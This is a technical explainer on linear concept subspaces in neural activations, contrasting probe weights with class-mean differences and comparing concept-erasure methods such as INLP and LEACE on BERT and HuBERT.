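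This does not apply to $k$ separate yes-or-no probes. Their weight vectors can span $k$ dimensions because the probes have no shared softmax denominator to cancel a shift applied equally to every logit.

### Where values differ and what a readout uses

A concept with $k$ values has two subspaces, each of at most $k-1$ dimensions. One is spanned by the differences between class means, and the other by the differences between a readout's weight vectors. They often differ because a good readout also has to compensate for variation within each class.

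Suppose the activations for each value follow a Gaussian distribution around their class mean, and that all values share the covariance matrix $S$. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds between two values as

$$\log\frac{P(i\mid a)}{P(j\mid a)} = (\mu_i-\mu_j)^\top S^{-1}a+c_{ij},$$

where $c_{ij}$ does not depend on the activation. The squared terms in the two Gaussian densities are identical and cancel. This readout is linear discriminant analysis, the method on which Park and colleagues based their category vectors. Under these assumptions, no other readout makes fewer errors, and its weight differences are $S^{-1}$ times the mean differences.

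Take mammals and birds from the three-mean example, with means $(1,0,4)$ and $(0,1,4)$. Let every coordinate have variance 1 within each class, and let coordinates 1 and 3 have covariance 0.5. The mean difference, bird minus mammal, is $(-1,1,0)$. The best weights are

$$S^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.33&0&-0.67\\0&1&0\\-0.67&0&1.33\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1.33\\1\\0.67\end{pmatrix}.$$

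The third coordinate now has a weight of 0.67, even though mammals and birds have the same average on that coordinate. The weight vector therefore no longer lies in the difference subspace.

On its own, the third coordinate contains no information about the class. But when it is 1 above its average of 4, the first coordinate is on average 0.5 above its class mean. Subtracting half of the third coordinate's deviation from 4 from the first coordinate reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.75 and leaves the difference between the class means at 1.

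The usual measure of how well a readout can separate two such classes is the squared difference between their means, relative to the noise. The corrected first coordinate contributes $1/0.75=1.33$ and the second contributes 1, for a total of 2.33. Orthogonal projection onto the difference subspace removes the third coordinate, which the correction requires, so the squared separation falls to 2.00. If mammals and birds are equally common, the best possible accuracy falls from about 78% to 76%. The loss grows with the correlation. At a covariance of 0.9, the full activation has a squared separation of 6.26 and allows 89% accuracy, while the projection still allows only 76%.

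The correction can also reverse the decision for a single activation. The projection of $(0.7,0.4,5.2)$ is nearer to the mammal mean and gives odds of about 1.35 to 1 for mammal. But the third coordinate is 1.2 above average, which suggests that 0.6 of the first coordinate is noise. The full activation gives odds of about 1.5 to 1 for bird.

Projecting onto the difference subspace loses information here only because the projection is orthogonal. An oblique projection can avoid this loss by sliding each activation along the direction $(0.5,0,1)$ until its third coordinate is 4. For example, it takes $(0.7,0.4,5.2)$ to $(0.1,0.4,4)$. This subtracts the predictable noise and keeps the squared separation at 2.33. It is equivalent to whitening the activations with the within-class covariance, projecting orthogonally, and changing the coordinates back. The difference subspace can therefore hold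 everything a readout needs, provided one projects along the right direction.

The model's output layer is also a linear readout, with one class per token. If the activations before each next token were Gaussian with a shared covariance $S$, the best difference between two tokens' unembedding vectors would be $S^{-1}$ times the difference between their mean activations. So even in a perfectly trained model, the difference between the unembedding vectors for "bird" and "mammal" need not be parallel to the difference between the mean activations that precede those tokens.

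The example relies on the two classes having the same covariance. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) analyses the more general case, in which the directions that best discriminate between categories vary from point to point. In an extreme case, two classes have the same mean but different spreads. If both are centred on 0 in one dimension, with variances of 1 and 4, an activation at 0 is twice as likely under the narrow class, and an activation at 3 is about 15 times as likely under the wide class. A subspace built from the class means misses this information because the means are identical.

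### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers faced the same problem when they trained classifiers on recordings from many sensors. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. Probe weights are a filter, and the difference between class means is a pattern.

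In the simplest example, one sensor records the brain signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance. The best filter is $(1,-1)$, which subtracts the second sensor from the first. The two weights are equal in magnitude, but the pattern is $(1,0)$ because the signal reaches only the first sensor. A surgeon who used the filter weights to locate the signal could therefore remove the wrong tissue.

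The largest weight can even fall on a sensor that has no signal. In another example, the class means are $(1.5,0)$ and $(-1.5,0)$, but correlated noise makes the best weights proportional to $(1,2)$. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for the first sensor, 0.04 for the second, and 0.92 for the weighted combination.

For a single filter $w$, the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the data. In the example of mammals and birds, multiplying $(-1.33,1,0.67)$ by $S$ gives back the mean difference $(-1,1,0)$. Using the covariance of all the data instead of $S$ changes only the length of the result. Haufe and colleagues prove a more general formula for several filters, which can convert the weights of a multi-class probe into patterns.

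*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) states that, for two classes, the mean difference is parallel to the discriminant weights if and only if it is an eigenvector of the within-class covariance $S$, meaning that $S$ can change its length but not its direction. In the example, $S$ maps $(-1,1,0)$ to $(-1,1,-0.5)$, so the condition fails. With more than two classes, the two subspaces coincide if $S$ maps the difference subspace onto itself.

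Their lemma also implies that the cosine between the two directions is at least $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest variance in any direction to the smallest. In the example, $\kappa=3$, so the cosine is at least 0.33. Its actual value is 0.92. A tighter bound from matrix theory, $2\sqrt\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, gives 0.87. But if $\kappa$ is 10,000, even the tighter bound is 0.02, so the two directions could be almost perpendicular.

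### How far apart they are in language models

The angle can be large in practice. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on 150 two-class probes of activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between a probe's weight vector and its pattern was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen, or angles of about 73° and 77°. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference between class means was 0.99. This high value is weak evidence about the models, because it follows algebraically for any probe close to linear discriminant analysis.

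Some of the gap may come from estimation error, because researchers often have fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) estimated mean differences and probe weights on separate halves of the same data. In one model, agreement between halves for English was 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for probe weights. For Yoruba it was close to zero for both, so mean differences are not always reliable either.

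Regularization keeps a readout from relying on poorly estimated variation and moves the readout towards the mean difference. One common form replaces $S^{-1}$ with $(S+\lambda I)^{-1}$. In the example, $\lambda=1$ gives weights proportional to $(-1.07,1,0.27)$, and $\lambda=10$ gives $(-1.00,1,0.05)$, which almost lies in the difference subspace.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, varied $\lambda$ to test a family of directions for two binary concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. On held-out texts, the best direction ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time. This direction was close to the one obtained by setting $\lambda$ to the average within-class variance. The mean difference did so only 60% to 89% of the time, so cancelling noise can matter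 much more in real activations than in the three-dimensional example.

For steering, the best directions were closer to the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at equal strength, measured by how much they disturbed predictions on unrelated text. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the model's preference towards true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. In the example, adding the weight vector $(-1.33,1,0.67)$ to a mammal's activation raises its third coordinate, even though birds are no higher than mammals on that coordinate. This kind of mismatch may explain why probe directions steer less well.

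The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe direction steered about as well as the mean difference, and intermediate directions had a 27% to 56% larger effect. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering. They measured the effect by pooling the probabilities of many positive and many negative words, so the log-odds were not exactly linear in the activation.

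*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also uses a family of directions between the filter and the pattern to deal with an unwanted concept. On the image dataset Waterbirds, results improved steadily as the direction moved closer to the pattern.

Mean differences also have a weakness, because they include everything that differs on average between two sets of inputs. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared modified and unmodified prompts for six concepts. One shared component dominated all six mean differences, apparently because each also reflected whether the prompt had been modified at all. The weight vectors of trained probes, by contrast, were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.05 in Qwen3-235B. The paper takes this as evidence that the probes found a separate direction for each concept,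 but near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence because random directions would also be nearly orthogonal.

One can measure how much of a readout lies outside a subspace of differences by projecting its weight vector onto the subspace and dividing the length of the remainder by the length of the whole vector. Desai and Narendra (2026), in *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction*, subtract this ratio from 1 to get a score. For mammals and birds, the remainder has length 0.67 and the weight vector 1.80, so the score is 0.63. Desai and Narendra built their own subspaces from differences between real images and synthetic versions of them, not from class means. Their score correlated with how useful the synthetic images were for training classifiers (0.77 to 0.99, depending on the embedding model), but they tested only five datasets.

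### What has no effect on the readout

Any linear readout ignores part of the space. If the rows of the matrix $W$ are the readout's weight vectors, it computes $Wh$. The span of the rows is the row space, and a component of $h$ perpendicular to it changes none of the scores. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, isolate this component with

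$$P_W = W^\top(WW^\top)^{+}W,\qquad h_\perp = (I-P_W)h,$$

where $P_W$ is the orthogonal projection onto the row space and the plus sign marks the pseudo-inverse. At the last layer, $h_\perp$ cannot affect the output. If a probe finds a concept only there, the output layer does not use it, and no intervention is necessary to establish this.

One model sorted images into 100 classes using activations with 192 dimensions. The row space of its output weight matrix had at most 100 dimensions, so at least 92 dimensions had no effect on the scores. Softmax can remove the effect of one more dimension, because raising all 100 scores equally doesn't change the probabilities.

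The training loss does not act directly on $h_\perp$, but $h_\perp$ can still change during training because the same earlier layers produce it and the rest of the activation. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk tested whether $h_\perp$ contained information about how large the trained model's error on an input would be. They drew 256 random directions, kept only the part of each that had no effect on the readout, and left them fixed throughout training. For a model that estimated the orientation of surfaces in photographs, the average share of the variation in error explained by a single direction rose from 1.7% to 5.2%. For a model that filled in missing parts of images, it rose from 0.1% to 1.0%. For the image classifier, it stayed at about zero. So $h_\perp$ can carry information about the task, but in these experiments a single random direction in it explained little of the variation in error.

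Zhou and Klindt prove that training leaves this component free to take any form. They assume that the true log-probabilities of the labels are linear in some hidden variables $z$, up to a shared constant, and that the activation has enough dimensions to represent the part of $z$ that matters for the labels. Every activation that minimizes the expected loss then has the form

$$h(z) = Az+\nu(z),$$

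where the readout ignores $\nu(z)$. The part that affects the output must be linear in $z$, while $\nu(z)$ can be nonlinear or arbitrary. If the activation has too few dimensions, even the part that affects the output is generally nonlinear at the optimum. In a test in which eight dimensions mattered, nonlinear encoders did better than linear ones with two, four or six dimensions, and both reached almost zero error with eight or ten. The theorem thus offers a reason to expect linear structure for concepts that the output depends on, but it gives no such reason for other concepts.

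How much of the activation affects the output odds depends on which tokens are compared. Gemma-2B has many more tokens than dimensions, so the differences between its unembedding vectors almost certainly span the whole space. Every component of the activation then affects the odds between some pair of tokens. But for a question with three single-token answers, 2,046 of the 2,048 dimensions have no effect on the odds among those answers.

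### Earlier layers

At an earlier layer, a component perpendicular to every relevant unembedding difference can still affect the answer, because later layers can move it into the readout's row space. Applying the final readout to an earlier activation can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the later layers swap two coordinates, and the unembedding difference between "bird" and "mammal" is $(1,-1)$. Applying this difference to an earlier activation of $(3,1)$ gives log-odds of 2 for "bird", but the activation at the last layer is $(1,3)$, so the actual log-odds are −2.

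If the later layers acted as a fixed matrix $J$, the right weights at the earlier layer would be $J^\top(u_{\text{bird}}-u_{\text{mammal}})$. In a real model the later layers are nonlinear, so $J$ can describe only the effect of small changes around a particular activation, and it varies from text to text.

Some evidence suggests that models change their coordinates considerably between the first layer and the last. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's input embedding with its unembedding vector and found that the two were largely orthogonal in several models that store them separately. Other models use the same vectors for both, so this comparison cannot reveal a change of coordinates in them.

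The final readout can still be useful for exploring earlier layers. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) runs a model on two matched inputs, subtracts one activation from the other at every layer, and multiplies the difference by the unembedding matrix. The tokens with the highest and lowest scores describe the contrast in words. If the tokens at a given layer make no sense, the contrast may still be present in coordinates that later layers have yet to convert, and a probe trained on that layer could find it.

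## Estimating the subspace and testing what it contains

With real activations, researchers have to estimate a concept's subspace from labelled examples. Some methods estimate the directions along which the class means differ, while others estimate the weights of a good readout. Naowarat and colleagues compared five such methods on a text model and a speech model and found that the choice of method can change the conclusion.

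### Five estimators

Multinomial logistic regression trains a probe with one weight vector per value, and the span of these vectors is the estimated subspace. Linear discriminant analysis uses the span of $S^{-1}$ times the differences between class means, where $S$ is again the covariance within each class. If the Gaussian assumptions of linear discriminant analysis hold, both methods approach the same subspace as the data grows.

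Centroid component analysis takes the span of the class means $\mu_i$. The cross-covariance method computes the covariance of each activation coordinate with a label that is 1 for inputs with a given value and 0 otherwise. If a share $p_i$ of the inputs has value $i$, the vector for that value is $p_i(\mu_i-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean of all activations. These vectors span the difference subspace.

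LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also uses the difference subspace but projects onto it obliquely. The five methods give the following results for the earlier example of mammals and birds with correlated noise.

| Estimator | Subspace for mammals and birds | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | span of (−1.33, 1, 0.67), given enough data | orthogonal |
| Discriminant analysis | span of (−1.33, 1, 0.67) | orthogonal |
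| Centroid components | span of (1, 0, 4) and (0, 1, 4) | orthogonal |
| Cross-covariance | span of (−1, 1, 0) | orthogonal |
| LEACE | span of (−1, 1, 0) | oblique |

### Removing a probe's direction is not enough

A trained probe seems to show where a concept is, so one might try to erase the concept by removing the component of each activation along the probe's weights. In the example, the best weights are parallel to $(-4,3,2)$, and the mean difference is $(-1,1,0)$. Removing the component along the weights leaves a mean difference of

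$$(-1,1,0)-\tfrac{7}{29}(-4,3,2)\approx(-0.03,\ 0.28,\ -0.48).$$

The class means still differ, so a new probe can separate the classes with 61% accuracy at best, down from 78%. Removing the new probe's direction as well lowers the accuracy to 52%, and a third round would remove the last of the three dimensions. Removing the mean difference instead lowers the accuracy to 50% in one step.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, addressed this problem with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, removes the directions it uses, and repeats this on what is left until the classifier does no better than chance. They applied it to the vectors of 15,000 words, half of them the furthest towards "he" on the he–she axis and half the furthest towards "she". A linear classifier told the two groups apart perfectly at first, but after 35 rounds its accuracy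 was 49.3%.

Ten rounds of INLP reduced the accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked differences, such as "woman" minus "man", reduced it only to 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions span the gender subspace. They used 300 classifiers for gender in BERT's 768-dimensional activations.

In the example of mammals and birds, the two class means differ along a single direction, yet INLP would remove all three dimensions. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how many dimensions a concept occupies.

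In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues replaced the 35 rounds with one projection along the difference between the two class means. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the nearest neighbours of other words less.

### When no linear classifier beats a constant guess

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that one projection is enough, and extends the result to any number of values. Suppose a linear classifier gives an activation $a$ the scores $b+Wa$, and we measure its errors with a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes. Then the average loss over a group of inputs is never lower than the loss for the group's average scores.

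According to the theorem, the best constant guess is optimal among linear classifiers for every convex loss if and only if all class means are equal. One half of the proof starts from equal means:

1. The average scores for inputs with value $i$ are $b+W\mu_i$.
2. Because the loss is convex, the average loss on these inputs is at least the loss for those average scores.
3. If every $\mu_i$ equals $\mu$, this lower bound is the loss from giving every input the same scores, $b+W\mu$. That is a constant guess, so the classifier cannot beat the best constant guess.

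For the other half, suppose the best constant guess is optimal under cross-entropy. This guess gives each value a probability equal to its frequency $p_i$, and all its weights are zero. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weights for value $i$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_i-z_i)\,a\big]=p_i(\mu-\mu_i),$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the input has value $i$ and 0 otherwise. If $\mu_i$ differed from $\mu$, a small change in the weights would lower the loss. All the means must therefore be equal.

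A projection thus erases a concept in this sense exactly when it sends every mean difference to zero. The differences span at most $k-1$ dimensions, so removing one dimension is enough for two genders, and removing two is enough for mammal, bird and fish. Belrose and colleagues tested this on 18 parts of speech in BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common part of speech.

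The theorem covers convex losses, but other measures can still reveal a difference. Suppose that 90% of mammals are at −1 and 10% at 9, while 90% of birds are at 1 and 10% at −9. Both means are zero, so logistic regression learns a weight of zero. But a threshold at zero classifies 90% of the animals correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can also rank one group above the other when their means are equal. In the example above, a random bird ranks above a random mammal 81% of the time.

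### Why LEACE projects obliquely

The theorem determines which directions a projection must remove, but not which subspace it must project onto. An orthogonal projection makes the smallest change for one choice of subspace, but another choice may allow a smaller change.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with two coordinates. The first is randomly −1 or 1, independent of the concept. The second is the first plus the concept's value, which is also −1 or 1. The mean difference lies along the second coordinate, so the orthogonal projection sets that coordinate to zero, and the average squared change is 2. An oblique projection can instead set the second coordinate equal to the first. This also removes the concept, but the average squared change is only 1, because the projection keeps the part of the second coordinate that the first predicts.

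In general, LEACE whitens the activations, removes the span of the whitened mean differences by orthogonal projection, and undoes the whitening. For two values with mean difference $\delta$, this simplifies to

$$r(a)=a-\frac{w\cdot(a-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the activations. The vector $w$ is parallel to the weights from discriminant analysis. In the terms of Haufe and colleagues, LEACE uses the filter to measure how much of the concept is present, and subtracts that amount of the pattern.

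For the earlier activation $(0.7,0.4,5.2)$, the best readout gave odds of 1.5 to 1 for bird. If mammals and birds are equally common, the overall mean is $(0.5,0.5,4)$. LEACE moves the activation away from the birds, to about $(0.89,0.21,5.2)$. The orthogonal projection moves it to $(0.55,0.55,5.2)$, because it doesn't use the information about the noise in the third coordinate. Over all activations, the average squared change is 1.36 for LEACE and 1.50 for the orthogonal projection.

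Among all linear or affine methods that equalize the means, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change under every inner product. Park and colleagues had to choose an inner product when they adopted the whitened space, but LEACE doesn't require that choice.

A newly trained linear probe would do equally well after the orthogonal projection and after LEACE, apart from the effects of regularization. Both projections remove the same subspace, so an invertible linear map turns one result into the other. But the later layers of a trained model are fixed, so the size of the change can matter a great deal. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's average loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an orthogonal method based on the cross-covariance. Erasing random subspaces of the same size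 left the loss at 0.69. The orthogonal method also lacked an offset to preserve the mean, which may explain part of the gap between the two methods.

An oblique projection can make a vector longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. In some models, this made the activations grow without limit at certain layers. Belrose and colleagues fixed the problem by mixing in enough of the orthogonal projection to keep the total variance from rising.

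One can also choose the projection to protect another concept rather than to minimize the change. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a later method, SPLINCE, that equalizes the means while preserving the covariance between the activations and a second label, such as profession.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

After 35 rounds of INLP on the word vectors, a neural network with one hidden layer could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy. A nonlinear classifier can separate classes even when their means are equal, as in the earlier example of two classes with different spreads. *Shielded Representations* (2023) therefore replaced INLP's linear classifiers with neural networks and used their gradients to decide how to move each activation. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless one knows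 in detail how the data arose.

Classes can also have equal means over a whole dataset but different means within subsets. Suppose that among nurses, women are at 1 and men at −1, while among surgeons, women are at −1 and men at 1. If all four groups are the same size, the overall means for women and men are equal, but gender is perfectly decodable within each profession.

Something similar may have happened when Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. For each profession, they compared how often a classifier correctly identified the women and the men in it. Erasure reduced the typical gap between the sexes from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised the gap again to 0.158, even though gender was no longer linearly decodable overall.

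Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2023), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, found another loophole. Suppose that erased activations have two coordinates, with women at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and men at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both groups have mean zero, so no linear probe for gender beats a constant guess. But if a classifier has four labels with the weights $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$, its highest-scoring label identifies the activation's quadrant, and therefore the gender. For example, an activation at $(1,1)$ gets the scores 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the classifier picks the first label.

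Each of the four scores is linear, and none helps a linear probe predict gender. Choosing the highest score is nonlinear, and this step recovers the concept. Earlier work had assumed that a language model's output layer could not use an erased concept because the layer is linear. The example refutes this, because the model then chooses among thousands of tokens from the layer's outputs.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell proved that probes cannot recover the erased concept from the predictions of a classifier with only two labels, provided that the probes' probabilities are rounded to two fixed levels. They also tested the theory on BERT's representations of biographies, after erasing gender with the adversarial method from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. Classifiers that chose between two professions revealed little about gender. Classifiers with four to eight labels recovered it perfectly,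 but the researchers had trained them to do so, and an ordinary profession classifier may reveal less.

### Four measures for a concept subspace

Most work on probes asks whether a subspace contains a concept, while work on erasure asks what remains outside it. Naowarat and colleagues combine both questions and add two about a second concept. Their four measures all come from linear probes:

- **Retention** is the accuracy for the concept inside the subspace.
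- **Leakage** is the accuracy for the same concept outside the subspace, after erasure.
- **Purity** is the error rate for a second concept inside the subspace.
- **Interference** is the error rate for the second concept outside the subspace, after erasure.

High retention and low leakage mean that the subspace contains the concept, and high purity and low interference mean that it is separate from the other concept. Each score lies roughly between the result for the full space and the result of always guessing the most common value.

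Naowarat and colleagues estimated each subspace on one set of data, trained the probes on another, and tested them on a third. Earlier studies often used the same data to estimate the subspace and to train the probes. The theorem guarantees that LEACE has no leakage only when those two sets are the same.

### Gender and profession in BERT

The text experiment used BERT's representations of biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. Numbers in the table are percentages, and purity and interference refer to gender. The last row gives the best possible score for each measure, except that a probe with fewer dimensions sometimes does slightly better on new data.

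| Estimator | Gender: retention | Gender: leakage | Profession: retention | Profession: leakage | Profession: purity | Profession: interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 60.3 | 99.1 | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Discriminant analysis | 99.3 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| Centroid components | 99.2 | 58.2 | 72.2 | 29.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
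| Cross-covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Best case | 99.1 | 53.5 | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

All five methods found a subspace that retained nearly all the information about gender, but leakage differed greatly between methods. After the logistic regression subspace was removed, a new probe still identified gender with 98.7% accuracy, the same failure as in the three-dimensional example but on a much larger scale. Removing the LEACE subspace reduced the accuracy to 58.6%, about five points above always guessing the majority gender.

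The LEACE row matches discriminant analysis on retention and purity, and the cross-covariance method on leakage and interference (within 0.1 points), so LEACE combines the best features of the two methods. These matches follow from the algebra. Inside the subspace, LEACE measures coordinates with the discriminant weights, so a probe receives the same information as it would from discriminant analysis. Outside the subspace, LEACE and the cross-covariance method both remove only the mean differences.

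Naowarat and colleagues conclude that a concept can have several high-retention subspaces because the activations are redundant. Conclusions about the shape of one may therefore not hold for another. Erasing a redundant concept can still take only one dimension. Suppose two coordinates each equal the gender label plus independent noise. The mean difference is then parallel to $(1,1)$. Removing this direction erases both copies of the label, because only the difference between the coordinates remains, and that is pure noise.

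Erasing gender with LEACE raised the error for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%, but erasing profession raised the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. A gender subspace has only one dimension, so it can overlap little with other concepts, while a profession subspace has up to 27. If most nurses in the data are women and most surgeons are men, the difference between the mean nurse and the mean surgeon also includes gender, just as the difference between mammals and fish included number when animal type and number were correlated.

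The purity scores fit this explanation. A probe inside the cross-covariance subspace for profession identified gender with an error of 0.8%. With LEACE, the error was 26.6%, perhaps because the discriminant weights treat gender differences within a profession as noise and partly cancel them.

Naowarat and colleagues repeated the experiment on versions of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions. The cross-covariance method now retained gender with only 72.9% accuracy, compared with 95.9% for LEACE, although both use the same subspace. The example of mammals and birds predicts this loss from orthogonal projection. Erasure with LEACE also worked less well on new data, with leakage rising to 68.5%. Even 28 random dimensions retained all of the linearly decodable information about profession, so for a concept this widespread, high retention alone does not show that an estimator has found a better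 subspace than a random one.

### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

Naowarat and colleagues examined two concepts, phone (speech sound) and speaker identity, in the 768-dimensional 11th layer of HuBERT, a model trained on speech recordings. They estimated the subspaces from five hours of speech by 40 people, then trained and tested the probes on speech from 40 other people. The same 39 phones were used in both sets.

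| Estimator | Phones: retention | Phones: leakage | Speakers: retention | Speakers: leakage | Speakers: purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 57.9 | 87.6 | 7.5 | 77.4 | 42.3 |
| Logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 |
| Discriminant analysis | 82.5 | 86.0 | 48.8 | 63.6 | 88.3 |
| Centroid components | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.1 | 54.3 | 38.7 |
| Cross-covariance | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.0 | 54.4 | 39.4 |
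| LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 |
| Best case | 87.8 | 7.8 | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 |

LEACE again had the best overall results, but it did not remove all phone information from new data. After erasure, a probe still identified phones 29.6% of the time, compared with 7.8% for guessing the most common phone. This is probably because LEACE equalizes the phones' means only in the data used to fit it. The same phone can have a slightly different mean in other recordings, and even a small remaining difference between phones helps a probe if there is little noise in that direction.

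The problem is more fundamental for speakers, because the means of 40 speakers differ along at most 39 directions, and 40 new speakers can differ along others. With LEACE, retention of speaker identity was 48.9%, far below the 79.9% accuracy for the full space, and leakage was 54.4%. To check that the new speakers were the cause, Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspace from the same recordings they used to train the probes. Retention was then nearly optimal, and leakage fell to chance.

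Interference was low in both directions. Removing any of the estimated speaker subspaces raised the error for phones by at most 0.3 points. Earlier studies had reached a similar conclusion with centroid components, but had not checked purity. A probe identified phones with an error of 38.7% in the centroid subspace for speakers, slightly lower than in a random subspace, and 88.3% in the LEACE subspace. The centroid subspace therefore contained a good deal of phonetic information, even though removing it did little harm.

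Would more speakers solve the problem? Naowarat and colleagues estimated new subspaces with LEACE from 1,172 speakers and varied the number of dimensions.

| Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
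| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

With 40 dimensions, the additional speakers helped only moderately. Leakage fell to 6.9% only when the speaker subspace had 500 dimensions, almost two thirds of the space, and a probe could identify phones inside that subspace about 70% of the time. With 700 dimensions, almost no speaker information was left in the remainder, but the error for phones had tripled from its original 12.2%. In this layer, linear erasure cannot remove all speaker information without damaging phonetic information.

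With 40 speakers for the estimate, no layer had a speaker subspace that generalized well. Early layers had higher retention but also higher leakage. The bound of $k-1$ dimensions applies only to the $k$ values in the data. Speaker identity is open-ended, so each new person can add another direction, up to the dimension of the activation space.

### Fewer dimensions than values

For a fixed list of values, far fewer than $k-1$ dimensions can be enough for decoding. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) studied BERT and an older language model, ELMo. They trained a projection to $d$ dimensions together with a small neural network that predicted the labels from the projected representations, then looked for the smallest $d$ that came within five percentage points of the best accuracy.

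Four to 10 dimensions were enough to predict 45 part-of-speech tags, such as plural noun or past-tense verb, depending on the model and layer. For 45 grammatical relations between pairs of words, 3 to 6 were enough. As a control, Hernandez and Andreas assigned tags to words at random. Predicting these tags usually took 128 or 256 dimensions, so the probe's flexibility alone does not explain the small subspaces.

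Most of this information was linear. In BERT's eighth layer, a linear probe for part of speech reached 91% accuracy on the full activation and 87% on a seven-dimensional projection. So few dimensions can be enough because a linear probe does not need a separate dimension for each value. If 45 class means lie around a circle, each one is farthest out in its own direction, so two dimensions would be enough to separate them if there were no noise. The threshold also applies to overall accuracy, so a subspace can meet it even if it confuses some rare tags.

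Erasing a concept can require removing many more dimensions than a probe needs to read it. If the means of 45 tags form a simplex, a projection has to remove 44 dimensions to make them all equal, even if seven are enough for a probe to identify most tags.

Hernandez and Andreas also found smaller subspaces within the larger ones. In many layers, about half the dimensions of the part-of-speech subspace were enough to distinguish different kinds of nouns or verbs, though this did not work for nouns in BERT's layers 0, 1 and 4. The subspaces did not correspond to small groups of individual coordinates. When the researchers deleted coordinates one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least to the probe, they had to keep about 512 of BERT's 768 to maintain part-of-speech accuracy. A better search might have found a smaller set.

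### When "subspace" means a spread of estimates

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, use "subspace" in a different sense. Their Gaussian Concept Subspace describes how much a probe's weight vector varies from one training sample to another. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird", they had GPT-4o write 5,000 descriptions of examples and 5,000 other descriptions. They trained 1,000 yes-or-no probes per concept, each on a sample of 2,000 descriptions. Then they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the probes' weight vectors, with a separate variance for each coordinate and no correlations between coordinates.

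The result is a distribution of weight vectors, not a linear subspace. If every coordinate has some variance, the distribution spans the whole space. Its spread also reflects the limited sample size. With larger samples, the weight vectors would normally be closer together, whereas the dimension of a difference subspace does not shrink with more data.

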